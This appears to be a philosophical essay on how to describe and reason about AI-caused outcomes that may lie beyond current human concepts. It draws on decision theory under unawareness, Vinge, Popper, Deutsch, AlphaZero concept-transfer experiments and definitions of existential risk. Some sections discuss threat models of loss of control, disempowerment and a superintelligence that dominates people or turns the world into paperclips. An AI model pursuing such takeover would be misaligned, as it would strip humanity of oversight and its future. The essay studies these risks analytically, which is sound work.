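# Describing and reasoning about AI outcomes that lie beyond our present concepts

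## What the question asks

Most forecasts of what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do to the world use familiar terms, such as extinction, war, mass unemployment, and the loss of human control over machines. Some researchers suspect that a sufficiently capable AI could change the world in ways that people don't yet have words for. The problem of describing such outcomes, and of reasoning about them while nobody can describe them, belongs partly to AI safety and partly to philosophy, particularly the part of decision theory that deals with possibilities people have not thought of.

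The difficulty is easiest to see in hindsight. Suppose that someone in 1700 asks a well-read forecaster to list the dangers of the twenty-first century. She writes down plague, famine, war, fire, flood and the return of a comet, and adds the worst result she can think of, the death of most people. She cannot write down "nuclear winter", the long cold that might follow a nuclear war, when soot from burning cities shuts out the sunlight and harvests fail. She knows about smoke, cold, war and failed harvests, but she has no concept of an atomic nucleus or of a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases particles that split others. Without these concepts she cannot say what kind of war this would be, or why a single war could darken the sky over whole continents.

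An ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations that a person or system uses to describe the world. The forecaster's ontology contains comets, kings and the four bodily humours of the old medicine, but not nuclei. An ontology-free description is one that would stay meaningful, and keep its truth value, whatever ontology replaced ours. "Most people die" looks like a candidate, because it meant something in 1700 and still does. "The humours of most people fall out of balance" does not look like one, because medicine has dropped the humours and no physician today could say whether the prediction had come true. But "Most people die" has survived only one change of concepts, and the definition requires a description to survive any change.

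An AI system may have its own ontology, in the sense that it models the world in terms its designers did not choose. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* describes a hypothetical AI with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make diamonds. A programmer would have trouble writing down by hand what counts as diamond, even though the goal looks easy to define exactly. A jeweller in 1700 and a chemist today would pick out mostly the same stones but define them quite differently, and a machine might use neither definition.

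Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every kind of thinking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it in relation to artificial general intelligence, which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence would by definition be far more capable than that, perhaps as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. This comparison is about competence, and it may or may not hold for concepts too.

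The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines AI alignment as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The intentions and values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The standard is human in each case, and people intend and value things under descriptions they already have. The glossary also defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition leaves open what the systems would then do, and in that respect it is closer to the forecaster's "most people die" than to "nuclear winter".

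### Uncertainty and unawareness

The forecaster is very uncertain about the future, but that is not why nuclear winter is missing from her list. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021) illustrates uncertainty with the example of a conservationist who wants to rid the land of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or she can keep uprooting it by hand. If the moth eats the cactus, her problem is solved; if it does not, the cactus thrives and she has wasted her resources. She does not know which will happen, but she knows both possibilities and can give them probabilities of, say, 0.9 and 0.1. Standard decision theory has a procedure for this kind of uncertainty.

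What has not occurred to her is that the moth might become a pest itself and eat native plants instead. That possibility falls under her second heading, where the moth leaves the cactus alone, but under that heading she has entered nothing worse than wasted resources. She can move probability back and forth between the 0.9 and the 0.1 for as long as she likes and the entry will still be wrong. (Australia did release such a moth in the 1920s, and it did eradicate the cactus. Other introductions of this kind ended badly.)

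Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility, in a given decision, if she could factor it into that decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Their category of limited awareness is deliberately broad, and includes both a forecaster who forgets to list smallpox, which she knows about, and one who cannot list nuclear war because she lacks the concept. Among missing concepts, they distinguish new combinations of familiar concepts, such as a planet-wide greenhouse effect for the early industrialists, from entirely new concepts, such as the electron for people before the late nineteenth century. They think the line between lacking a concept and forgetting to consider it is far from sharp where decisions are concerned. For outcomes beyond human concepts, though, the cases that matter are those in which even a careful check would not have supplied the missing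 item.

People may also be unaware of their own options. Steele and Stefánsson recount that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, its decision-makers could not have considered the effect on the climate. They were presumably also unaware of wind and solar power as large-scale energy sources. They chose hydropower over imported coal, which was arguably a good choice, but they did not know one of the best reasons for it. The forecaster is in the same position with remedies, since she can put smallpox on her list but not the vaccine that ended it.

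Unawareness means not having conceived of a possibility, or having conceived of it too coarsely to evaluate it. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026), an essay on whether anyone can justify an action by its total consequences, distinguishes this from uncertainty, under which we can precisely specify the outcomes we are trading off.

Nuclear winter is a case of the coarse kind. The forecaster's list includes "war", "famine" and "most people die", and a nuclear winter that killed most people would make all three true, so she has conceived of it in a loose sense. But "most people die" also covers a plague, and a town council would prepare for a plague quite differently than for a nuclear war. Because she doesn't know that the heading includes a nuclear outcome, she can't say how likely that outcome is or what would make it less likely.

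Complete unawareness requires a danger that none of the forecaster's headings covers, and a violent solar storm might qualify. It can disable electrical grids across a continent, but it would have harmed nobody in the Europe of 1700, which had no grids. A long blackout might cause famine, but it need not, and the blackout itself is not a plague, a war or a flood, so it doesn't belong under even her vaguest heading. As her awareness grows, she splits coarse headings into finer ones (refinement) and adds the missing ones to her list (expansion).

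There is one further entry that she could make, and a prudent forecaster probably would make it. At the bottom of the page she writes "or something that is not on this list". This is the catch-all, the hypothesis that makes a list of possibilities exhaustive. If the headings above it are H₁ to Hₙ, the catch-all C is the statement that none of them is true:

C = not (H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ)

Either some heading is true or C is, so the probability that at least one heading is true and the probability of C must add up to one. DiGiovanni's companion essay *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* calls the headings the awareness set, meaning all the hypotheses someone is aware of, and adds the catch-all to them. The catch-all gives the solar storm a place on her page. It doesn't help with nuclear winter, which already had a place under a heading that was too coarse. Adding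 a catch-all therefore accounts for missing headings, but it doesn't solve the problem of unknown possibilities in general.

The catch-all is also an odd sort of hypothesis, because it has no content apart from what it excludes. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a tenant choosing between renting and buying a home. Their table of possible outcomes labels the catch-all column "???", and each outcome in that column is the tenant's choice followed by "???". They doubt that the catch-all is well defined if it is supposed to cover every other way the world might be, since a person would need some grasp of all the possibilities to subtract her own list from them. A more modest catch-all, which stands only for whatever she suspects she has left out of her reasoning, seems acceptable to them for someone who knows that her awareness is limited.

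### Means, outcome and standards

Public debate about AI contains a broad version of the claim that something lies beyond our concepts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning, finds versions of one chain in four speakers. In this chain, a superintelligent AI need not be conscious, embodied or similar to a human mind, so its cognition, goals or methods can lie outside human imagination and current frameworks. People then fail to recognise or predict it, which allows it to dominate or harm them. Nearly all of this concerns the machine. The chain describes the world the machine would leave behind only with the word "harm", which we already understand, and does not address how anyone should judge that world.

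Someone may not know any one of three separate things: the means an AI uses, the resulting state of the world, or the standards by which to judge that state.

A forecaster can describe an outcome usefully without knowing what would cause it. Someone writing before nuclear weapons could correctly list, among the dangers of our century, that an enemy may destroy a great city in a single morning. Even if she wrongly imagined ten thousand cannon doing it, somebody who lived near a great city could take the warning seriously without knowing any physics. Similarly, an AI system could gain control of a company or an army by some technique that no human has thought of. We would not be able to describe the technique beforehand, but we could still say in ordinary words that the system controls the army.

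The forecaster may be unable to state the outcome itself. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and industrial gases thinned it in the twentieth century. A thinner ozone layer is an outcome rather than a method of producing one, and she has no concept of ozone or ultraviolet light. At best she could record some of the effects, such as more cases of sunburn and clouded eyes. She could not tell from these what had changed, by how much, or whether the change would reverse itself. An AI might likewise alter some feature of the world that human science has not yet identified, and people might notice a few effects without having a name for the cause.

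Her standards can fail her even when she understands everything she is told. If we told her that in our century people in many countries are free to deny God in print, and that most of the remaining kings have no power, she could picture this quite accurately. She might well add it to her list of dangers. Her standard for judging it is clear, but many readers today would reject her verdict.

In other cases her standard doesn't settle the question. A hospital ventilator can keep a patient's lungs moving, and so the heart beating, after the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. Someone could explain the machine to her in simple words until she had all the facts, and she might still not know whether the patient was dead. In 1700, breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody needed a standard that distinguished them. The word "die" also appears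 in the one sentence on her list that seemed safe from any change of concepts. If an AI brought about a future in which it was unclear who counted as a person, or what counted as a person's own choice, we might likewise have a full description of that future and still not know how our standards applied to it.

Calling the effects of AI inconceivable tells us little without specifying what we can't conceive of. A result may be easy to state even if the methods that produce it are inconceivable. If the standards for judging the result are in doubt, we may know the methods and the result in every detail and still not know whether to call the result a catastrophe.

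### What remains to be answered

James Fearon, a political scientist, asks how anyone can "constructively define" a superintelligence that "by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, take him to be discounting the threat for this reason, and they reply that a threat which is hard to conceive of need not be improbable. Their example is viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk. Even if this reply is right about probability, it doesn't answer Fearon's question about how to define a superintelligence.

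The first question is whether anyone can state the risk without relying on today's categories, so that the statement would still be true or false after those categories had gone. The second is what people can infer about the risk if nobody can state it fully, how they should estimate it, and what they should decide. The second question matters in practice even while the first is unanswered. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for the most advanced AI systems, expects firms, regulators or both to be responsible for quantifying those systems' risks, even under light regulation. These bodies need a clear conception of what can go wrong, but according to the paper nobody can list all the relevant events, so the set of outcomes to which they would like to assign probabilities is itself uncertain.

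## Could an outcome lie beyond human concepts?

A forecaster needs a description that doesn't depend on today's categories only if AI could bring about something those categories miss. Whether it could depends on what "beyond our concepts" means. An outcome is unfamiliar if nobody has the concept for it yet but people could learn it from a good explanation. Nuclear winter was unfamiliar in 1700, but a tutor could have taught the forecaster about nuclei and chain reactions in a year or two, and she could then have added it to her list. An outcome is inexpressible if no explanation could make any human grasp it. History is full of outcomes that were once unfamiliar, and it would be surprising if AI produced none. It is much less clear whether any outcomes are inexpressible, and people often treat arguments for unfamiliar outcomes as if they also supported inexpressible ones.

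### Extrapolation and greater intelligence

The best-known argument that we cannot see past a certain point comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first put the idea in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to the *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* page of his website. He argues that animals solve new problems about as fast as natural selection does, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" simulations in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals. He calls their arrival the Singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reports that science-fiction writers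 felt it first, because their most careful extrapolations kept ending in something they could not know.

Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster. We could reach the same conclusions as such a mind, given enough time, so speed alone would not produce anything inexpressible. "Strong superhumanity" would involve a different kind of mind. Vinge admits that it is hard to say what this would be like, but he gives the example of a dog's mind running at very high speed. A thousand years of dog thoughts would probably not add up to one human insight. If machines could surpass us as we surpass dogs, some of their ideas might stay out of our reach no matter how long we had.

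Vinge still makes predictions in the same essay. He says he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He lists the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results, and he imagines minds of human ability serving as components of larger ones, some with a dedication to their task that would put them in a mental hospital today. A reader in 1993 could understand all of this. Vinge evidently thought these guesses had some value, which they would not have if every model failed at the Singularity.

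Vinge later made a milder claim. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the idea with him on the email list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technological change. There he reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This difference in understandability is a matter of degree, and it leaves open whether humans could understand such progress with effort. Robin Hanson, an economist who had tried to get the list to examine Vinge's claim closely, complained that it now seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans.

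Another participant, Michael Lorrey, proposed that the Singularity is a horizon, which recedes as the observer advances, so people whose own intelligence grew along with the technology would always be able to imagine the next stage. Vinge agreed that somebody who became greater than human would see it that way. He still preferred the word "Singularity", because the human mind had been flexible enough to cope with past horizons, and he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. He also doubted that somebody changed this much would still be the same person. An embryo of four cells does become a child, but it seems odd to say that the embryo came to understand more. Whether it is true that "no human could grasp" an outcome therefore depends on who still counts as human. People as they are now might be unable to understand an outcome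 that their altered descendants would find ordinary.

Vinge's argument relies mostly on a comparison with animals, which Hal Finney tested on the email list. Finney considered the common claim that we will understand superhuman minds about as well as insects understand us. He pointed out that insects probably understand nothing in our sense, so he based the comparison on the working model of the world built into their instincts. A butterfly's model includes large animals as possible threats, so the butterfly correctly avoids humans, some of whom do try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done well for thousands of years by relying on a few regularities in human behaviour. Finney concluded that we could likewise expect to predict some simple things about superhuman minds, at the level of detail that our own models capture.

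This is a good correction to the comparison, but it should reassure us less than it seems to. Natural selection fitted the flea's instincts to its hosts over a very long time, during which countless fleas died. Nothing had fitted the moth's instincts to electric light, and they lead it to circle a street lamp until it is exhausted. We would meet a superintelligence without any such history of selection. Our simple predictions might hold, or they might fail as the moth's instincts do, even if they had always worked before.

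Vinge gives a reason to distrust extending present trends past the arrival of much more capable minds. He gives no reason to think we can't predict that new concepts will arrive, and he predicts this himself. The idea now called Vingean uncertainty, that one can be confident of a more capable agent's result without foreseeing its steps, is a separate matter. Vinge's case for concepts that we could never learn rests on an analogy with dogs, which may or may not hold for humans.

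### Predicting a concept before anyone has it

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued from logic rather than from comparisons with animals. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict its course, as some Marxists predicted the end of capitalism. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from his preface. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history, and no scientific theory of historical development could serve as a basis for such predictions.

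The argument depends on the second step. Popper thought it nearly self-evident, because if we could anticipate today what we will learn only tomorrow, we would already know it today. For example, if someone in 1957 had had a full and clear idea of the internet, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that this was not a proof, and he later published one in *The Open Universe* (1982). The proof aims to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

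The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Old Stone Age are talking about the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years, because he has just invented it.

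Someone could still predict that a new concept will come without predicting which one. Suppose the first speaker had said, "Within ten years somebody will find a much easier way to move heavy loads." He could have said this without inventing anything, he might have had good evidence for it, and his listener could have prepared for a world in which loads moved more easily. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions a similar reply to Popper, that people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Knowing what it would do was enough for their prediction to be about a future invention.

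Mises Wire prefers a more direct objection. Popper's second step is true only because he defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and that we don't have now. This definition doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge. Similarly, a student doesn't know the answers to the exam questions whose answers she doesn't know, but that doesn't tell us whether the exam contains any such questions. Mises Wire still considers it a very reasonable bet that there will be important discoveries nobody has anticipated, but the reason is the historical record and has little to do with logic. Philosophers of science make a related argument from the theories that earlier scientists failed to conceive of.

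Popper himself did not claim more than this. In the same preface he writes that his argument is compatible with many social predictions, for example that certain economic developments will take place under certain conditions. It rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. A forecast of what a superintelligence will do is mostly a forecast of what it will discover, so Popper's argument counts against detailed accounts of the world after its arrival, but not against the vaguer forecast that it will discover some way of getting what it aims at.

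Neither Popper nor MacIntyre supports the idea that some outcomes are inexpressible. MacIntyre's story would not work if the wheel were inexpressible, because the speaker invents it by describing it, in Stone Age words, to a listener who understands him. Their language lacked the concept, but the speaker could explain it using words they already had.

### The case that we could understand it

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that nothing explicable lies permanently beyond human understanding. He starts from the fact that some computers are universal, which means that with enough memory and time they can perform any computation that any other computer can. Deutsch thinks that people are similarly universal in that they can create and understand explanations without any fixed limit on their subject. If an explanation is too long for one person to hold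 in mind, or would take more than a lifetime to work through, people can get help from paper, from each other and eventually from technology that extends memory and speed.

If Deutsch is right, Vinge's strong superhumanity doesn't exist, or at least doesn't include explanations we could never follow. They would presumably agree about the dog, but Deutsch would reply that humans have crossed a line that dogs haven't, and that there is no second line above us. Their main disagreement is whether that second line exists. It's hard to see what evidence available now would settle this, because we might not notice such a line, just as a dog can't tell that it lacks anything.

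Following an explanation is also different from understanding it. A careful clerk with enough paper could check every line of a ten-million-line proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Computational universality guarantees only that the clerk can do the checking, so Deutsch has to assume that a mind that can follow every step can also understand the whole. Even if that assumption holds, his claim is about what humans could understand in principle, and an explanation that would take four centuries to absorb is of little use to a regulator who has a month to decide.

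A different argument starts from physics. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a superintelligence is bound by the same physical laws as we are, though it accepts that trying to understand one can look hopeless. A superintelligence will need energy from a source such as the sun, the Earth or the Moon. The Carnot limit, which caps the share of heat that any engine can turn into work, will apply to its engines. It will have to move energy to where it is used, probably over branching networks like our grids and pipelines. The essay suggests that any energy technology it builds will probably be "something that humans had at least considered", even if we never got it to work. Its advice on making paperclips will be to buy good equipment, choose cheap metals and build near the raw materials, and we will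 be able to understand that advice even though it will be better than a consultant's.

Energy is a favourable case for this argument because the relevant physics is unusually well understood and people have already thought hard about the options. Even so, a similar essay from 1700 would have gone wrong. It could have listed wood, coal, wind, water and muscle with some confidence, but nuclear power would not have been on the list or under any of its headings. The modern essay replies that a superintelligence is very unlikely to overturn the physical laws we know now, which seems fair for energy production.

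Physical laws rule out some outcomes, but they don't determine which of the others will happen. The laws were the same in 1700 as they are today, and they permitted absolute monarchy, joint-stock companies, patent law and the internet, none of which is a new way of generating power. We can learn something from the limits of an engine about the means available to an AI and about physical outcomes such as how much energy it uses, but we can learn very little about who or what will make decisions in a world with that much energy, and nothing about what standards to judge that world by.

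### Teaching machine concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides some evidence. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. According to the physics essay, it mostly rediscovered what people already knew, including openings that humans have played for centuries. When DeepMind researchers examined its network, they found quantities similar to those that human players calculate, such as the balance of material, and many more that they could not interpret. Experts could usually understand the purpose of its moves, and the few that baffled them often made sense after they played out some variations.

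Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied what remained uninterpreted in AlphaZero to find out whether it had concepts that humans lack, and whether the best human players could learn them. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, and counted something as a concept if it could be passed on to another agent and that agent then did better on a task that needs it.

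Inside the network each chess position becomes a long list of numbers, z, and the researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, v, in the space of these lists. To find such directions they took positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with worse lines that the search had rejected. They then looked for the sparsest v that separated the two at every step t:

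minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for all t

Here z⁺ₜ comes from the selected line and z⁻ₜ from a rejected one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which is small when most entries are zero. The idea is that AlphaZero's search selected the line because some concept was more present in it, and v is a candidate for that concept. When a plan works by avoiding a concept, the inequality is reversed.

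Schut and colleagues kept only the candidate concepts that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of the network from a set of example positions, which removed 97.6% of them. They then tested for novelty by checking whether patterns in AlphaZero's own games reconstructed a concept better than patterns in human games did, and dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts. They also compared 17,184 positions from each source. In one late layer of the network, the AlphaZero positions spanned 8,269 dimensions and the human ones 7,857, although the two sets of raw positions spanned almost the same number. The researchers take this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games do not. Another possible explanation is that the network encodes its own games in finer detail because it trained on them.

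Four leading grandmasters then took part, among them the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
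| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

These percentages are based on very few puzzles. Each player was given four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, making 12 or 16 per stage. The fourth player's gain was therefore one extra puzzle, and the four players together went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to about 24. The study compared each player's first and second scores, which came from different puzzles that may have varied in difficulty. However, the scoring was strict. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong.

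The concepts themselves are more informative than the scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop that will have to retreat at once. The attack provokes a pawn move that slightly weakens the enemy king, and this weakness lets AlphaZero sacrifice its queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the square where AlphaZero's bishop would retreat, and called the provocation "clever" after seeing the solution. He or she missed all four puzzles on this concept at first, then solved two of the four new ones. The lesson on another concept, which put space and active pieces ahead of material, did not help. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before that lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

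We can describe all of this in ordinary chess language, and Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combined known ideas in ways that go against human principles. In Steele and Stefánsson's terms, the concepts are more like the greenhouse effect for early industrialists than like the electron. This is partly because the researchers discarded concepts that the student network could not learn and searched only for those that take the form of a single direction. A concept that no human could learn would have had little chance of reaching the grandmasters. The 97.6% also does not measure the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that lies beyond us, because the candidates before filtering included known concepts and patterns that applied to only one position.

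The experiment also has a limit that a better filter would not remove, which is that every chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. However strange AlphaZero's concepts were, they were still ways of reaching a result that a beginner can describe. The experiment gives some evidence that people can learn unfamiliar methods from a machine that outplays them, but it can't show whether a much more capable system, acting in a world without fixed rules, would produce results that we can describe.

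A comment on the physics essay suggests that chess may be too simple a game to generalise from. Perfect play holds no surprises in noughts and crosses and a few in chess, and it may hold more in Go, which has many more possible strategies. Schut and colleagues cite move 37, which AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind system, played in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and experts still discuss it. If this progression continues, the reassuring lesson from chess is weaker for a domain as rich as the whole economy.

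### New words for machine concepts

If people and machines have different concepts, people could try to name the machine's. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose neologisms, new words for human concepts that the machine should learn or machine concepts that humans should learn. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers. The method adds one new word to a model's vocabulary and adjusts only the numbers for that word, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the model is unchanged for anyone who doesn't use the word.

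Two of their demonstrations use a new word to convey a human concept to Gemma, a language model from Google. In one, the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for long answers of a stated length. Gemma never met the length requirement when asked in normal English, but met it much more often with the new word. In the other, they trained a new word to mean something like "give me a different answer". When asked in normal English to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma picks 5 or 7 so often that after 100 guesses it has only about a 20% chance of having hit a randomly chosen target, whereas random guessing would reach 69% after ten. The new word raised the success rate considerably.

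These results are useful for controlling a model, but a third experiment bears more directly on whether humans can grasp a machine's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scores so that it would mean "good" by Gemma's standard. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, they got effusive text. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused to give a recipe and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were among the answers it scored lowest. The difference in average scores was modest, 3.8 against 3.2 out of 5. Still, the researchers learned something about Gemma's standard that they would have missed by using the English word "good", and they could report it in English.

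Hewitt and colleagues also answer the objection that we already have all the words we need. They concede that existing language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps at great and awkward length, but argue that new words make expression more convenient and powerful. Without the word "house" we could still describe a house each time one came up, but conversation would be slow and nobody would coin "houseboat". So even committed advocates of new vocabulary claim only that descriptions of machine concepts may be too long to use, not that machines have inexpressible concepts. They add that a new word helps only when the concept is within the learner's reach, a condition they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

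For systems far beyond today's, the length of a description may matter most. If a full description of an outcome ran to a million pages, the outcome would be expressible in principle, but no parliament would read the description. Replacing long passages with short terms can help, but only if people have time to learn what the terms mean.

### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

The problem would be smaller if capable minds tended towards the same concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they do, because the world's structure makes some summaries of it much more useful than others. Most AI systems would therefore end up with concepts similar to ours. For example, the concept of a tree is useful to anyone who has to predict what happens in a forest. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the related Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks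 represent the same things in increasingly similar ways as they grow more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They tested this by checking which items different networks place close together, and found more agreement among more capable networks, though it remained far from complete.

The fact that machines agree with one another is only limited evidence that they will agree with humans. Networks that learn from human writing and photographs agree partly because people chose what to write about and what to photograph. Very capable systems might also grow more like one another and less like us. If there is a single best way to model the world, humans may not have found it, and several superintelligences could all find it and share an ontology that we lack. AlphaZero, which had no human games to imitate, shared many human chess concepts but also had a large number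 that nobody could interpret.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. They grant that models and people have come to share more concepts in recent years, as models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing decent poetry and computer code. But this happened while machines were catching up with human ability. Machines that surpass it will do things we don't know how to do, and there is no obvious reason for the overlap to keep growing. Their argument is plausible, though it relies on predictions about superhuman systems, not measurements of them.

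Even if an AI had a completely alien ontology, outcomes could still be expressed in human terms. The AI could model the world in terms that no human shares and still predict very accurately how people would describe a given situation, since predicting people is useful for many purposes. It could then translate for us if it had a reason to. But an AI that can describe an outcome in human terms does not necessarily aim at outcomes that humans would approve of.

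### Telling the unfamiliar from the inexpressible

We can't examine an outcome that hasn't happened, but we can examine a plan that an AI system proposes or a feature of the world that it has already changed. A few signs help show whether the plan or change is hard to understand because it is unfamiliar or because it lies beyond human concepts.

The easiest way to describe an unfamiliar outcome is by its effects. The Stone Age speaker could say that loads would become easier to move, and the first forecasters of television could say that people would see distant events. If we can say what an outcome would do to things we already recognise, we can express at least that part of it, which may be the part that matters for a decision. It would be harder to describe an outcome that changes nothing we can recognise, and harder to explain why we should fear it.

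A better test is the one Schut and colleagues used, whether people do better on new cases after studying examples, and it applies well outside chess. Engineers who study a machine's solutions to ten problems and then anticipate its solution to the eleventh have learned something, even if they can't put it into words yet. Failure is harder to interpret. The grandmaster who did not pick up AlphaZero's preference for space may have needed more examples, as the researchers suggest. Failure is stronger evidence if the best people in a field have had plenty of time and examples and still do no better on new cases than they did at the start.

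Another useful sign is whether explanations get shorter over time. When a subject is merely new, the first explanation is long and clumsy, and later ones shrink as people coin terms and reuse them. If every new case has to be explained from scratch, and nothing learned from one helps with the next, then people are collecting descriptions without acquiring a concept. This could happen with an inexpressible outcome, but it could equally happen with one that has no pattern to learn.

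Some outcomes only appear familiar. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues warn that such a label encourages people to assume the machine's concept is the human one, though the two may differ systematically. The remedy is to test the label by using it to make predictions about unusual cases. If an AI system reported that a policy would make people "free", for instance, one would want to check which odd arrangements it also counted as freedom before assuming it meant what people usually mean by the word.

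None of these signs helps with a case like the patient on the ventilator, where people understand the facts and lack only a standard for judging them.

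## Stating the risk in terms that assume less

"Extinction" is the most familiar word for what AI might do to us, but whether it applies depends on whether a person is a living body or the mind that the body supports. The same question arises when a ventilator keeps a patient's body alive after the mind is gone, and we have to decide whether the patient has died. Other wordings avoid this question but depend on something else, such as who has power over whom or what makes a future good.

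### From named harms to physics

Of the ways to state a risk, naming the harm depends most on present categories. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Anyone can tell what would make this forecast come true. "Mass unemployment" is almost as clear today, but it presupposes jobs, wages and people who need them. In a society where nobody worked for pay, it would be unclear whether to count everyone as unemployed or no one.

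Named harms are also hard to compare with one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, each of whom spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity. The researchers classed a financial loss as catastrophic from $100 billion, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives the equivalent in lives as more than a million deaths. The researchers ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. Nobody can place an unnamed outcome on such a scale without translating it into deaths, dollars or votes.

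*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) first considers defining an existential catastrophe as extinction, "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". In its example, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. By this definition the catastrophe is the eruption, although the regime's takeover did most of the damage. The paper still recommends the term "extinction risk" wherever it fits, because everyone understands it. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch prefers to keep "existential risk" for extinction, because people will agree more easily on what extinction is than on what else would be equally bad.

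A second kind of wording describes a relation between agents. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to influence its own future. Neither term specifies what an AI would do, so both cover many outcomes that nobody has named. Critch and David Krueger define control as "the human ability to retain or regain control of a situation", which is circular. They call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop it. All these terms assume that humans and AI systems are separate parties, and so do formal measures of control, which require someone to decide whose control to measure.

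Nick Bostrom defines existential risk without naming the parties involved. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes existential risks as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity". His full definition, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord quote, covers risks that threaten either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives Toby Ord's later definition as the extinction of humanity or an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive. These definitions can cover a harm we have no name for, but applying them requires a standard for what counts as "desirable" or thriving.

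In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including us. It is intelligent and comes from Earth, so if we count it as life, Earth-originating intelligent life has survived. We can then call the outcome an existential catastrophe only by judging that a future full of paperclips isn't desirable.

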